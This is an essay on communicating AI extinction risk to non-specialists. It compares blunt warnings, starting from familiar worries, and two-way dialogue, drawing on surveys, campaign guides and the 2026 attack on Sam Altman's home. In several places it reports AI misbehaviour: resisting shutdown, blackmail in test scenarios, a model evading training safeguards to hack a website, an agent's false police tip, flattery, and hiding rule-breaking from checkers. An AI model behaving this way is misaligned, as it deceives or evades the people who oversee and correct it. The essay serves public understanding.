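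The films are more useful here than their reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2*, the computer network Skynet attacks humanity after its frightened operators try to switch it off. The four sentences leave out resistance to shutdown, among other things, but film audiences have been familiar with the idea since 1991. However, Skynet resists because it has become self-aware and sees people as enemies, while the AI in Nicky Case's story about pi resists without any feelings about people. A listener who assumes that a dangerous AI must have Skynet's motive will look for anger or consciousness, and will be reassured by a polite chatbot.

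The comparison can also make people think of robots when they weren't already, since Pew found that far more Americans think first of chatbots than of robots.

The reply is that details can wait until the speaker has the listener's attention. This is often true in conversation. When the father smiles and mentions the film, his daughter can agree that people can't switch the thing off there either. She can add that a real system wouldn't need to hate anybody to resist being shut down, because it would have a job that it couldn't finish once it was off. That takes ten seconds and builds on something he already knows. With a poster or a short video, she can't respond to him, so he is left with the film as he remembers it.

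Speakers also have to correct the right detail. KISS replaces the robots with a virus but keeps the AI malicious.

### Saying it as if it were normal

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more concerned with how openly people state their real views. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she talks about the threat as obvious and serious.

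He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that he thought superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He found this understandable, because people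 who believed that everyone might die would hardly ask for an annual report. Listeners notice when a remedy is far too small for the danger, a mismatch he calls "fishy". He admits that the episode fits his friend's view as well as his own.

The point about remedies also applies to conversations at the dinner table. In the earlier conversation, the sister never told her brother how bad she thinks the outcome could be. A speaker who fears extinction but mentions only small problems misleads people about what she thinks, even if she means to be tactful.

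But a speaker can be uncertain about the danger and still state it plainly. Soares tells people to say what they believe, and he believes that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would follow his advice by saying 5%, which is alarming enough, and would go against it by claiming to be as certain as he is. Acting as if the danger were obvious also doesn't help when the listener can't see it, because people who feel they should already agree will keep their real objections to themselves, and the speaker can't answer them.

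Soares also suggests asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and most-cited researchers don't. This may stop someone from treating the worry as a fringe belief, but it appeals to authority without explaining any of the argument. They could reply that Yann LeCun, who is also among the most-cited researchers, thinks the fear is misplaced. Soares acknowledges in a footnote that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash, and says that by courage he means what people say, not their tone.

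### The book with the blunt title

Soares and Yudkowsky followed their own advice in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Soares had noticed that blunt talk was going well in private meetings with Washington officials, and he hoped that a successful book and the interviews about it would bring the subject into ordinary public debate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes the disagreement over strategy. Those who favour small steps think moderate language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might respond to someone who speaks clearly. Alexander observes that each side believes its own message and also happens to think it is better public relations, which is some reason to be suspicious of both.

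Soares's evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People to whom the two had only a remote connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction didn't answer, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The friend who had helped write SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

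Praise from five out of seven readers is a good result for a book with that title, and it undermines the claim that serious people will laugh at the subject. It is weaker evidence for bluntness, because nobody sent a more cautious version to a similar group, and these readers might have praised that one as well. They were also responding to much more than a blunt claim, since the first of the book's three parts explains why AI is dangerous. We can therefore learn little from their praise about how people respond to a plain statement of four sentences.

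A title without "might" in it is also an easy target for critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding to claims that their own AI work will destroy the world, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom and said that anyone who read its title would expect a book full of evidence. A listener told that everyone *will* die can also reject the whole claim by finding one plausible way to survive.

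### A draft for Facebook

*How I'm telling my friends about AI Safety* contains a Facebook post that someone with no special credentials drafted and showed to LessWrong readers for comment. The post opens with the heading "Why AI might kill us all", then concedes that this may sound a little crazy. The author told the LessWrong readers about being nervous of sounding that way. Soares would presumably advise leaving out the concession.

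The draft compares AI to a lightsaber, which can cut through anything, including its owner's arm. It then tells the story of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes in ways that make people regret them. Someone wishes that everyone would smile more, and a virus paralyses everybody's face into a smile. Someone wishes for world peace, and the easiest way to get it is to kill everyone. If the wish also forbids deaths, everyone ends up in a coma. The author's list of dangers to forget about includes killer robots, an AI that turns evil and an AI that becomes conscious and wants freedom. So the draft removes the malice that the KISS author leaves in. It gives a reason an AI might resist shutdown even without malice, which is that almost any wish is more likely to come true if nobody turns the AI off. It also explains why rival companies and countries would keep going.

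All this takes well over a thousand words. The author set out to get people's attention with a plain claim, then found that it still needed most of the usual explanation.

That explanation contains a mistake, which friends could easily accept along with the conclusion. The draft says that AI will be too literal because computers do exactly what people ask and never know what they mean. A commenter called this an old, bad argument, since a generally intelligent system would understand what people mean. Chatbots provide some evidence for the commenter's view, since they can answer sloppy questions sensibly. Someone replied that an AI might know what people meant and not care, but doubted that non-technical readers would gain anything from the distinction.

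Non-specialists would gain quite a lot from a plain statement of the danger at the start. Those who picture AI as an over-literal genie will think the problem is over once AI understands ordinary speech, which it mostly does already for everyday requests. An explanation could say that a system may understand a request perfectly well and still pursue whatever its training taught it to pursue. That is no harder to read than the story of the genie and the wishes.

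### Violence and despair

Critics of blunt warnings also worry about what frightened people might do. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an outside gate on fire. No one was hurt. Authorities allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw it and, less than an hour later, threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that, according to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document in which he wrote of planning to kill Altman and of humanity's "impending extinction".

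The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), and he also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It isn't certain that the attacker acted alone, since police were looking in June for a woman they thought might have helped, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

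Some people immediately blamed the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had helped incite. Others answered that AI executives have also predicted disaster. Altman is one of them, so a rule against alarming statements would have to apply to AI companies too.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. The suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence, its moderators warned him over one ambiguous message, and he never had a role in the group or attended its events. He had also asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether talking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI's account in Duffy's CNN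 report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, he stopped posting after being told it would.

The suspect had apparently spent time among people who discuss extinction, and he wrote about it himself. That doesn't show that the warnings caused the attack. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted that nobody knew which events or content had led him to violence. Even if his beliefs did contribute, he could have formed them from long, careful essays as easily as from a blunt slogan. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time.

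Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before there was a broad movement to turn people's fear into political action. The article also notes that decades of talk about the existential stakes of climate change haven't brought the violence one might have expected, which is a reason to doubt that warnings alone are to blame. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, more isolated, desperate people would act alone. This is plausible, but PauseAI has an interest in saying it, and if the suspect is guilty, access to two such groups did not stop him.

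A speaker doesn't have to hide what she believes, but she has reasons to be careful. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. Some statements go much further than naming a danger. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after clips emerged in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words.

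Yudkowsky's essay explains why violence would fail even if the danger is as great as he thinks. If one company closed, others would buy the chips it had wanted, and if one researcher stopped, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. He thinks only a law that applies everywhere could work. This reasoning depends on the competition step, which the four-sentence pitch barely mentions. Someone who hears only that big companies are building a machine that could kill everyone may well picture a few culprits who could be stopped one by one.

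The pitch also ends with everyone dead or powerless and gives the listener nothing to do about it. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a LessWrong essay, treats despair as a pitfall of approaches based on fear. Sherman now says the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them they can make a difference. The Facebook draft handles this better than the professionals' four sentences because it asks friends to talk to their political representatives and explains why companies won't stop by themselves. The woman at dinner could add a fifth sentence saying that governments could agree on limits and that she has written to her representative to ask for them.

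## The case for starting from present-day concerns

If an aunt already worries about fake videos or cloned voices, her niece could ask about those first and work towards the larger danger. People who recommend this approach think listeners will follow an argument further if it begins with something they already value or fear. Two organisations that campaign on AI risk have published guides to such conversations, but neither cites any test of its advice.

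### Two guides

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* has six steps. The speaker opens with a value almost everyone shares, that technology should work as intended. Nobody wants a car that blows up or a medicine with unexpected side effects. She then explains the worry in plain words: many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than people soon, and there is a good chance people won't be able to control them. After that she points to real incidents, tells how she came to care about the subject, asks what the other person thinks, and finishes with reasons for hope and something the other person can do.

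A listener who hears the steps in this order learns almost at once that people might lose control of AI. The Center prefers "human extinction" to "existential risk" because newcomers understand it. Its advice is closer to the blunt approach than its gentle tone suggests. The step called "Listen first" comes fifth, so a speaker who followed the list in order would describe the danger, cite incidents and tell her own story before asking any questions.

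In *Talking to friends and the public*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most dangerous AI, advises speakers to leave their largest claim until last. They begin with what AI can do today, including tasks it already does better than people. Next they discuss near-term problems that people worry about and show how current trends could make them worse. They then explain the longer-term risks, quoting experts and giving examples of societies preparing for distant dangers, such as NASA's 2022 test of knocking an asteroid off course. If a listener is sceptical, the speaker should acknowledge the point and then move on to the main message.

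The Center tells speakers to speak without a script, admit uncertainty and be genuine. ControlAI also recommends humility, but it supplies ready-made lines and relies more on authority. It quotes Sam Altman saying the bad case is "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These quotations have the same weakness as Soares's appeal to Nobel laureates.

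They will not impress the aunt, who takes this kind of talk for advertising. OpenAI's newer statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls human control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. She could fairly call the first half a sales pitch. She may find someone who has left the business more credible. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

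### Bridges, reactors and real incidents

ControlAI's comparisons are easy to remember. People inspect bridges and aircraft closely because failures kill, so they should expect powerful AI to be inspected just as closely. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, which is a large part of what AI safety campaigners want. But engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, and nobody can do the equivalent for an AI system. A listener who takes the comparison literally will think that more inspection is enough to solve the problem.

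Comparing AI with nuclear power conveys that some precautions have to come first. According to ControlAI, early nuclear scientists planned containment, cooling and fail-safes before any reactor ran, because nobody can add basic safety features afterwards. However, the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in 1942, had control rods but no cooling system or radiation shield, and the nuclear industry added important safeguards to working reactors after later accidents. The comparison also can't show why an AI system might resist shutdown, since a reactor does nothing to stop people from switching it off.

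Another suggested line begins, "You know how climate change became an existential threat". Only some listeners will share that premise. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 66% of voters who backed Democratic candidates for Congress called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, compared with 15% of those who backed Republicans. The speaker would have to persuade many of the second group about climate change before she could start discussing AI.

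Real incidents also need care. The Center mentions deepfake frauds that fooled executives, AIs that blackmailed people, and ChatGPT encouraging a teenager towards suicide. In a deepfake fraud, the AI does what the criminal wants. The best-known blackmail cases took place in scenarios that researchers had invented, and a speaker should say so before her listener finds out. The teenager is probably Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose death in 2025 led to a lawsuit. This example comes closest to the safety argument, because a company that sells a chatbot does not intend it to encourage suicide.

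By late 2026 there were incidents that fit the argument better. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions an OpenAI model that got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Either story would show the brother an AI system doing something its developers did not want. A speaker who uses them can explain part of the larger argument while describing current events.

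### From jobs, bias and misinformation to AI safety

The Center suggests that three common worries lead naturally to AI safety. People who worry about unemployment are often worried about losing control of their own lives. People who worry about bias may be worried that AIs won't learn what we want them to learn. Worry about misinformation may come from distrust of what AI systems say, which raises the problems of reliability and deception. These connections can help people understand AI safety only if the familiar problem works the same way as the AI safety problem, because otherwise listeners take on the worry without the reasoning behind it.

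**Unemployment and loss of control.** Employers need workers, and governments need people who earn and pay taxes, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose much of that power even if every system obeyed its owner, and they could gradually lose control of the future. Unemployment is connected to that kind of loss of control, but not to the kind the woman at dinner had in mind, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals and resists correction. A worker whose boss replaces him with a machine has lost control to the boss, who still controls the machine. Better unemployment benefits would help the worker, but they wouldn't address the danger of a system that nobody controls.

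The word "control" hides this difference. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on a September 2026 poll, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going. He moved from jobs to control on his own, but he was describing his own helplessness. A speaker who took this as agreement about alignment would misjudge the common ground. ControlAI makes a similar leap from facial recognition to "unprecedented levels of control and manipulation", since mass surveillance is something people do to other people.

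**Bias and alignment.** Suppose a company trains a system to pick job candidates by showing it ten years of the company's hiring decisions. The managers want the best people, but the system learns to prefer the kind of people they used to hire. Nobody wrote that rule, and it may go unnoticed until someone checks the results. This is the most useful of the three links because it gives the listener an everyday example of the early steps of the safety argument.

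A biased hiring system doesn't illustrate the later steps, because it doesn't gather resources or obstruct the people who retrain it. Some unfair systems also do what their owners intend. An insurer might want a system that charges poor districts more, and better alignment would only help the insurer. If a listener is worried about who benefits from a system, calling this a technical problem of learning the right goals doesn't address the worry.

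**Misinformation and deception.** The aunt's fake videos and cloned voices come from people who use AI to lie, and the AI is working as they intend. A chatbot that gets a shop's opening hours wrong has made a mistake. An AI system would be deceiving people if, for example, it hid from the people who check its work that it had broken a rule. Only this third case connects closely with the larger danger, because people can't correct a system if they can't trust its reports about what it has done. A speaker can get there from a chatbot's false answer by asking how anyone would know when the system is wrong about its own work, but not from a fraudster's fake video. Unfortunately, misinformation, the least direct route to the larger danger, was the top concern in Clearer Thinking's survey.

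The Center says only that people's worries "often" or "may" have these roots, and the speaker can ask whether they do. A shorter version, the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, names jobs, privacy and misinformation as starting points but doesn't explain how privacy is connected to losing control of AI.

### Are the hopeful facts still true?

To keep the listener from despairing, the Center says that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to government evaluations, that thirty countries coordinate through safety institutes, and that people are calling for treaties. Some of these claims are wrong as of late 2026.

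The American institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but they don't have to agree. CBS News found that the standards for these reviews were secret, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or say whether a company had taken part. Some testing is happening, since Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

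Britain's AI Security Institute is a better example. In October the government promised it another £120 million, and it is still testing leading models. In December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed a simulated cyberattack that the institute had spent five months preparing, one of them in just over five hours. But the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make them share a model, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that both companies might withhold new ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. That is well short of thirty, although countries without an institute could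 also be coordinating.

Calls for international agreement on AI have become more common. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped for a global agreement and would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

Even accurate news about testing can undermine the speaker's point about the limits of tests. If she comforts her brother by saying governments test the models, he can reasonably conclude that they have dealt with the problem. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. She could tell her brother that some governments test some models, that companies can refuse, and that a law could change this. That is less comforting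 than the Center's list, but it gives him something specific to ask his representative for.

### Three barriers to a message about extinction

Starting with a nearby harm may be polite, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, think it is also necessary for building a political movement. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media campaigns to raise concern about AI. They accept that AI might cause human extinction. They think that warnings about it fail with the public for three psychological reasons:

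- People avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on more tightly to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat will expect it to grow elevenfold. Forecasts of rapidly improving AI therefore feel unrealistic.
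- People engage less with things that they can't relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films supply some pictures of one, but also make it seem like fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Some of their own evidence also counts against the first barrier. In their Google search data, the largest rise in interest followed news of suicides linked to chatbots, which people who avoid thoughts of death would presumably avoid too. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They argue that it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so the danger was not remote from their experience. This fits the idea that people need a personal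 reference, but it is also evidence against the first barrier, because those viewers watched a film about mass death.

Poor intuition for exponential growth mostly affects how soon people expect the danger. Someone who thinks AI will improve slowly can still understand why a very capable system with the wrong goals would be hard to stop, since none of the six steps in the argument depends on the rate of growth. The lack of a personal reference is the most convincing of the three barriers, and the one a speaker can do most about, by choosing an example from the listener's own life.

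### What people in five countries worried about

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues care about this low ranking, or low salience, because politicians have little reason to act on a worry that voters put near the bottom of the list.

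People were far more worried when asked about AI's effect on things they cared about. Sixty per cent were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and 69% if the child had a romantic relationship with one. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, gives the last figure as 67%. Only 31% of people were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure and benefit people who are already doing well, rather than as a separate problem.

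AI has probably become more important to the public since then. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* covered a 2026 poll in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Many of them described scenarios in which AI takes control. But when Pew asked American voters about the 2026 congressional elections, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. These surveys asked different questions, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

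### A movement of ordinary people

An article in Transformer takes the political argument further. It describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race, which attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. It argues that a larger movement has to include people whose lives AI is already affecting, such as graduates who can't find work and women whom strangers have humiliated with fake nude images.

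The campaigner John Sherman is mainly worried about extinction but says that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants campaigners to approach parents who are anxious about their children and neighbours who object to a new data centre. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, calls worries about jobs, surveillance and children the "symptoms" and sees the underlying problem as a group of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives.

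McCoy's diagnosis could unite many people, but like the belief that company heads are simply greedy, it suggests that putting better people in charge would solve the problem. Someone who joins a protest because they agree with McCoy may support the same law as the woman at dinner without sharing her worry.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement with room for everyone's concerns will drop existential risk, and that the demands that draw crowds make poor policy. McCoy replies that Congress will pass something about AI regardless, and that whoever turns up in numbers will shape it. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about a particular harm will produce general rules. Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They concede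 that the outrage could instead end with age limits for chatbots. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain, so even strong present-day concerns may not lead to political action.

### Getting stuck, or feeling steered

A listener may be happy to discuss jobs or children and never reach the larger claim about AI risk. This matters less to a campaigner who needs a vote than to someone who wants her family to understand her. For example, an aunt might decide to limit her grandson's screen time and still not know why her niece is afraid of AI.

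She may also notice that her niece is steering her. The Center warns that people shut down when someone treats them as a "potential convert", but it also describes their concerns as "entry points" for the speaker's own. ControlAI's bridging technique is even riskier, because many people recognise it from interviews in which politicians use it to avoid questions. A grandmother who has just described a lonely boy will not be pleased if she realises that her niece was using his story to bring up superintelligence.

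The speaker can reduce both problems by choosing a concern that contains part of the argument and by saying early on that she has a larger worry. Suppose the aunt says that her grandson spends every evening talking to a chatbot, and that it bothers her how the chatbot agrees with everything he says. Her niece could explain that companies train chatbots partly on which answers people like. People like agreement, so a chatbot can learn to flatter them even if nobody at the company wanted it to. "That's a small version of what frightens me," she might say. "They train the really powerful systems in much the same way, and I think one of those could end up working against us. I'd like to tell you about it, but I want to hear about him too." The aunt now knows what her niece wants to talk about and can say no, in which case her niece can raise it another time.

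## The case for dialogue instead of persuasion

The niece who lets her aunt decide whether to hear more still hopes to persuade her. Researchers in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other, would find the same fault in all three approaches so far. Whether the speaker teaches the background, names the danger or starts from the grandson's chatbot, she has decided in advance what the listener should end up believing, and she treats the listener as someone to correct.

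Persuasion rests on the deficit model, which assumes that people will stop doubting once they know more. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published an influential report on the public understanding of science. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the report reflected scientists' anxiety that the public was unable or unwilling to understand correct messages about risk. Using evidence from sheep farmers, he argued that this attitude is self-defeating, because people trust experts less when experts treat them as ignorant, which makes the experts more anxious about the public.

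### The wrong soil

In May 1986 thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists were confident that three weeks would be enough, but the government then extended the ban indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne published his study.

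The scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills are acid peat, where caesium stays within reach of the roots, so the lambs kept eating contaminated grass. Meanwhile, scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell. Farmers who followed this advice paid for extra feed and lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time.

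The farmers knew things the scientists needed to know. In one trial, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep inside them. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Other experts suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys. There is so little of it that, according to one farmer, the sheep would have turned the valley into a desert within days.

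Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists said they could rule this out, because the mixture of two forms of caesium showed that the fallout was fresh. When Wynne asked farmers why they didn't believe this, many talked about the secrecy that followed the 1957 fire. At first he thought they were avoiding the question, but he later realised that they were judging the new claim by thirty years of experience with the people making it. It later emerged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest included fallout from weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

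The case became a standard example. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) retells it, opening with a remark by a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

### What a listener might know about AI

The aunt who thinks AI companies' warnings are advertising is reasoning much as the farmers did. She judges the warnings by what she knows of the people who make them, and a clearer explanation of how companies train chatbots wouldn't change her opinion of those people.

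But the farmers were also specialists in hill sheep, and it's less obvious what an ordinary listener knows about AI that a researcher doesn't. That depends on the question. A researcher can learn from a nurse whether anyone on a night shift has time to check what the software recommends, which matters a great deal if the argument is about people losing the ability to supervise AI systems. The researcher probably can't learn much from her about whether training can leave a system with goals nobody intended, because she has no comparable experience of that.

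Two-way engagement lets people influence a decision before specialists have made it. In Cumbria, the scientists could have asked farmers to help design the bentonite trial and admitted how little they knew about caesium in peat. For national decisions, some governments have used citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people question specialists and write recommendations. If the government has already decided what to do, an assembly only publicizes that decision.

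### What worries AI researchers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London apply this criticism to AI, arguing that it is flawed to attribute public mistrust to ignorance. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed. In June and July 2024, they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses.

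The researchers most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible harms. The British public had picked the same three in a 2023 survey. The two groups differed much more about benefits, with 36% of the public thinking that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. Because people who understand AI well chose the same harms as the public, the results are evidence against the idea that the public is afraid because it doesn't understand AI.

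The survey is weaker evidence about existential risk. When asked what worried them most about AI, 3.4% of researchers gave an answer about existential risk, and O'Donovan's group presents the figure as a corrective to the attention the subject receives. But a researcher who sees a real chance of catastrophe might still worry more about misuse, so the figure doesn't show how many researchers think the risk is real. It also depends on how the group sorted the answers. Adding the separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment would bring the total to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. The survey also found that 5.4% worried most about non-experts misunderstanding AI, so the deficit model seems to have supporters among AI researchers too.

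O'Donovan and colleagues say their results also support the prediction about uncertainty. The prediction may be true, but their survey is a poor test of it. They found that researchers have many different worries, but each researcher could still be quite sure of his or her own. Only 5% of researchers, compared with 25% of the British public, answered "don't know" when asked whether companies may train AI on any publicly available text and images. Also, only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and most of those worked at universities, not at the companies that build the largest systems.

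The group wants researchers and policymakers to focus on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That would be an odd rule for a dialogue, because the woman at dinner is a member of the public and the rule would exclude her worry before anyone had heard it.

### When the words are missing

In her essay *Public engagement with AI* (Making Science Public, June 2025), Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, describes a webinar whose speakers wanted AI researchers to hear more voices from outside their field. She agreed, but wondered whether people outside the field could understand the researchers. She follows AI researchers online and mostly doesn't understand them. To her, "alignment" suggests making AI good or safe in some general way. Researchers who use the word may be thinking of a specific fault, such as a system that finds a way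 to score well without doing the task, and they study such faults with mathematics that she finds alien. Without shared concepts, she suspects, public discussion either stays at the level of "AI should be safe" or turns to familiar products such as chatbots and driverless cars.

She probably overstates how much understanding people need to share. People who don't know what a gradient is can still discuss whether an AI agent should be allowed to move money without asking anyone. But they need to know that such agents exist and that nobody wrote out their behaviour in advance. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will have trouble joining in, even if the others listen respectfully. So dialogue also needs some baseline knowledge, and it matters who decides what that includes.

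### Whose baseline?

A speaker who sets out to teach the facts about AI will be tempted to include things that only people like her believe.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that experts disagree about the likelihood and severity of losing control of AI. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news summary from November 2026, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%. Others called it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group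 thought too little was known to give a number.

Specialists disagree even about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI had already arrived, 24% expected it within two years and 4% thought it impossible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. Some may well have given both answers, since a person can expect a good result and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off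 by about ten points even if the sample were random.

They also disagree about which danger matters most. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says superintelligence built with present methods would go catastrophically wrong. Yann LeCun thinks the biggest danger is a few organisations controlling the AI through which everyone gets their information.

The most useful attempt to sort out what is in dispute comes from two groups of opponents. One wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The other, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised not to find any. The two groups then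 wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November. Together with the international report, it suggests a list of facts that nearly all specialists accept:

- Developers train AI systems on examples and do not write their behaviour line by line.
- Researchers understand little of what happens inside these systems.
- A system that passes its tests may behave differently in use.
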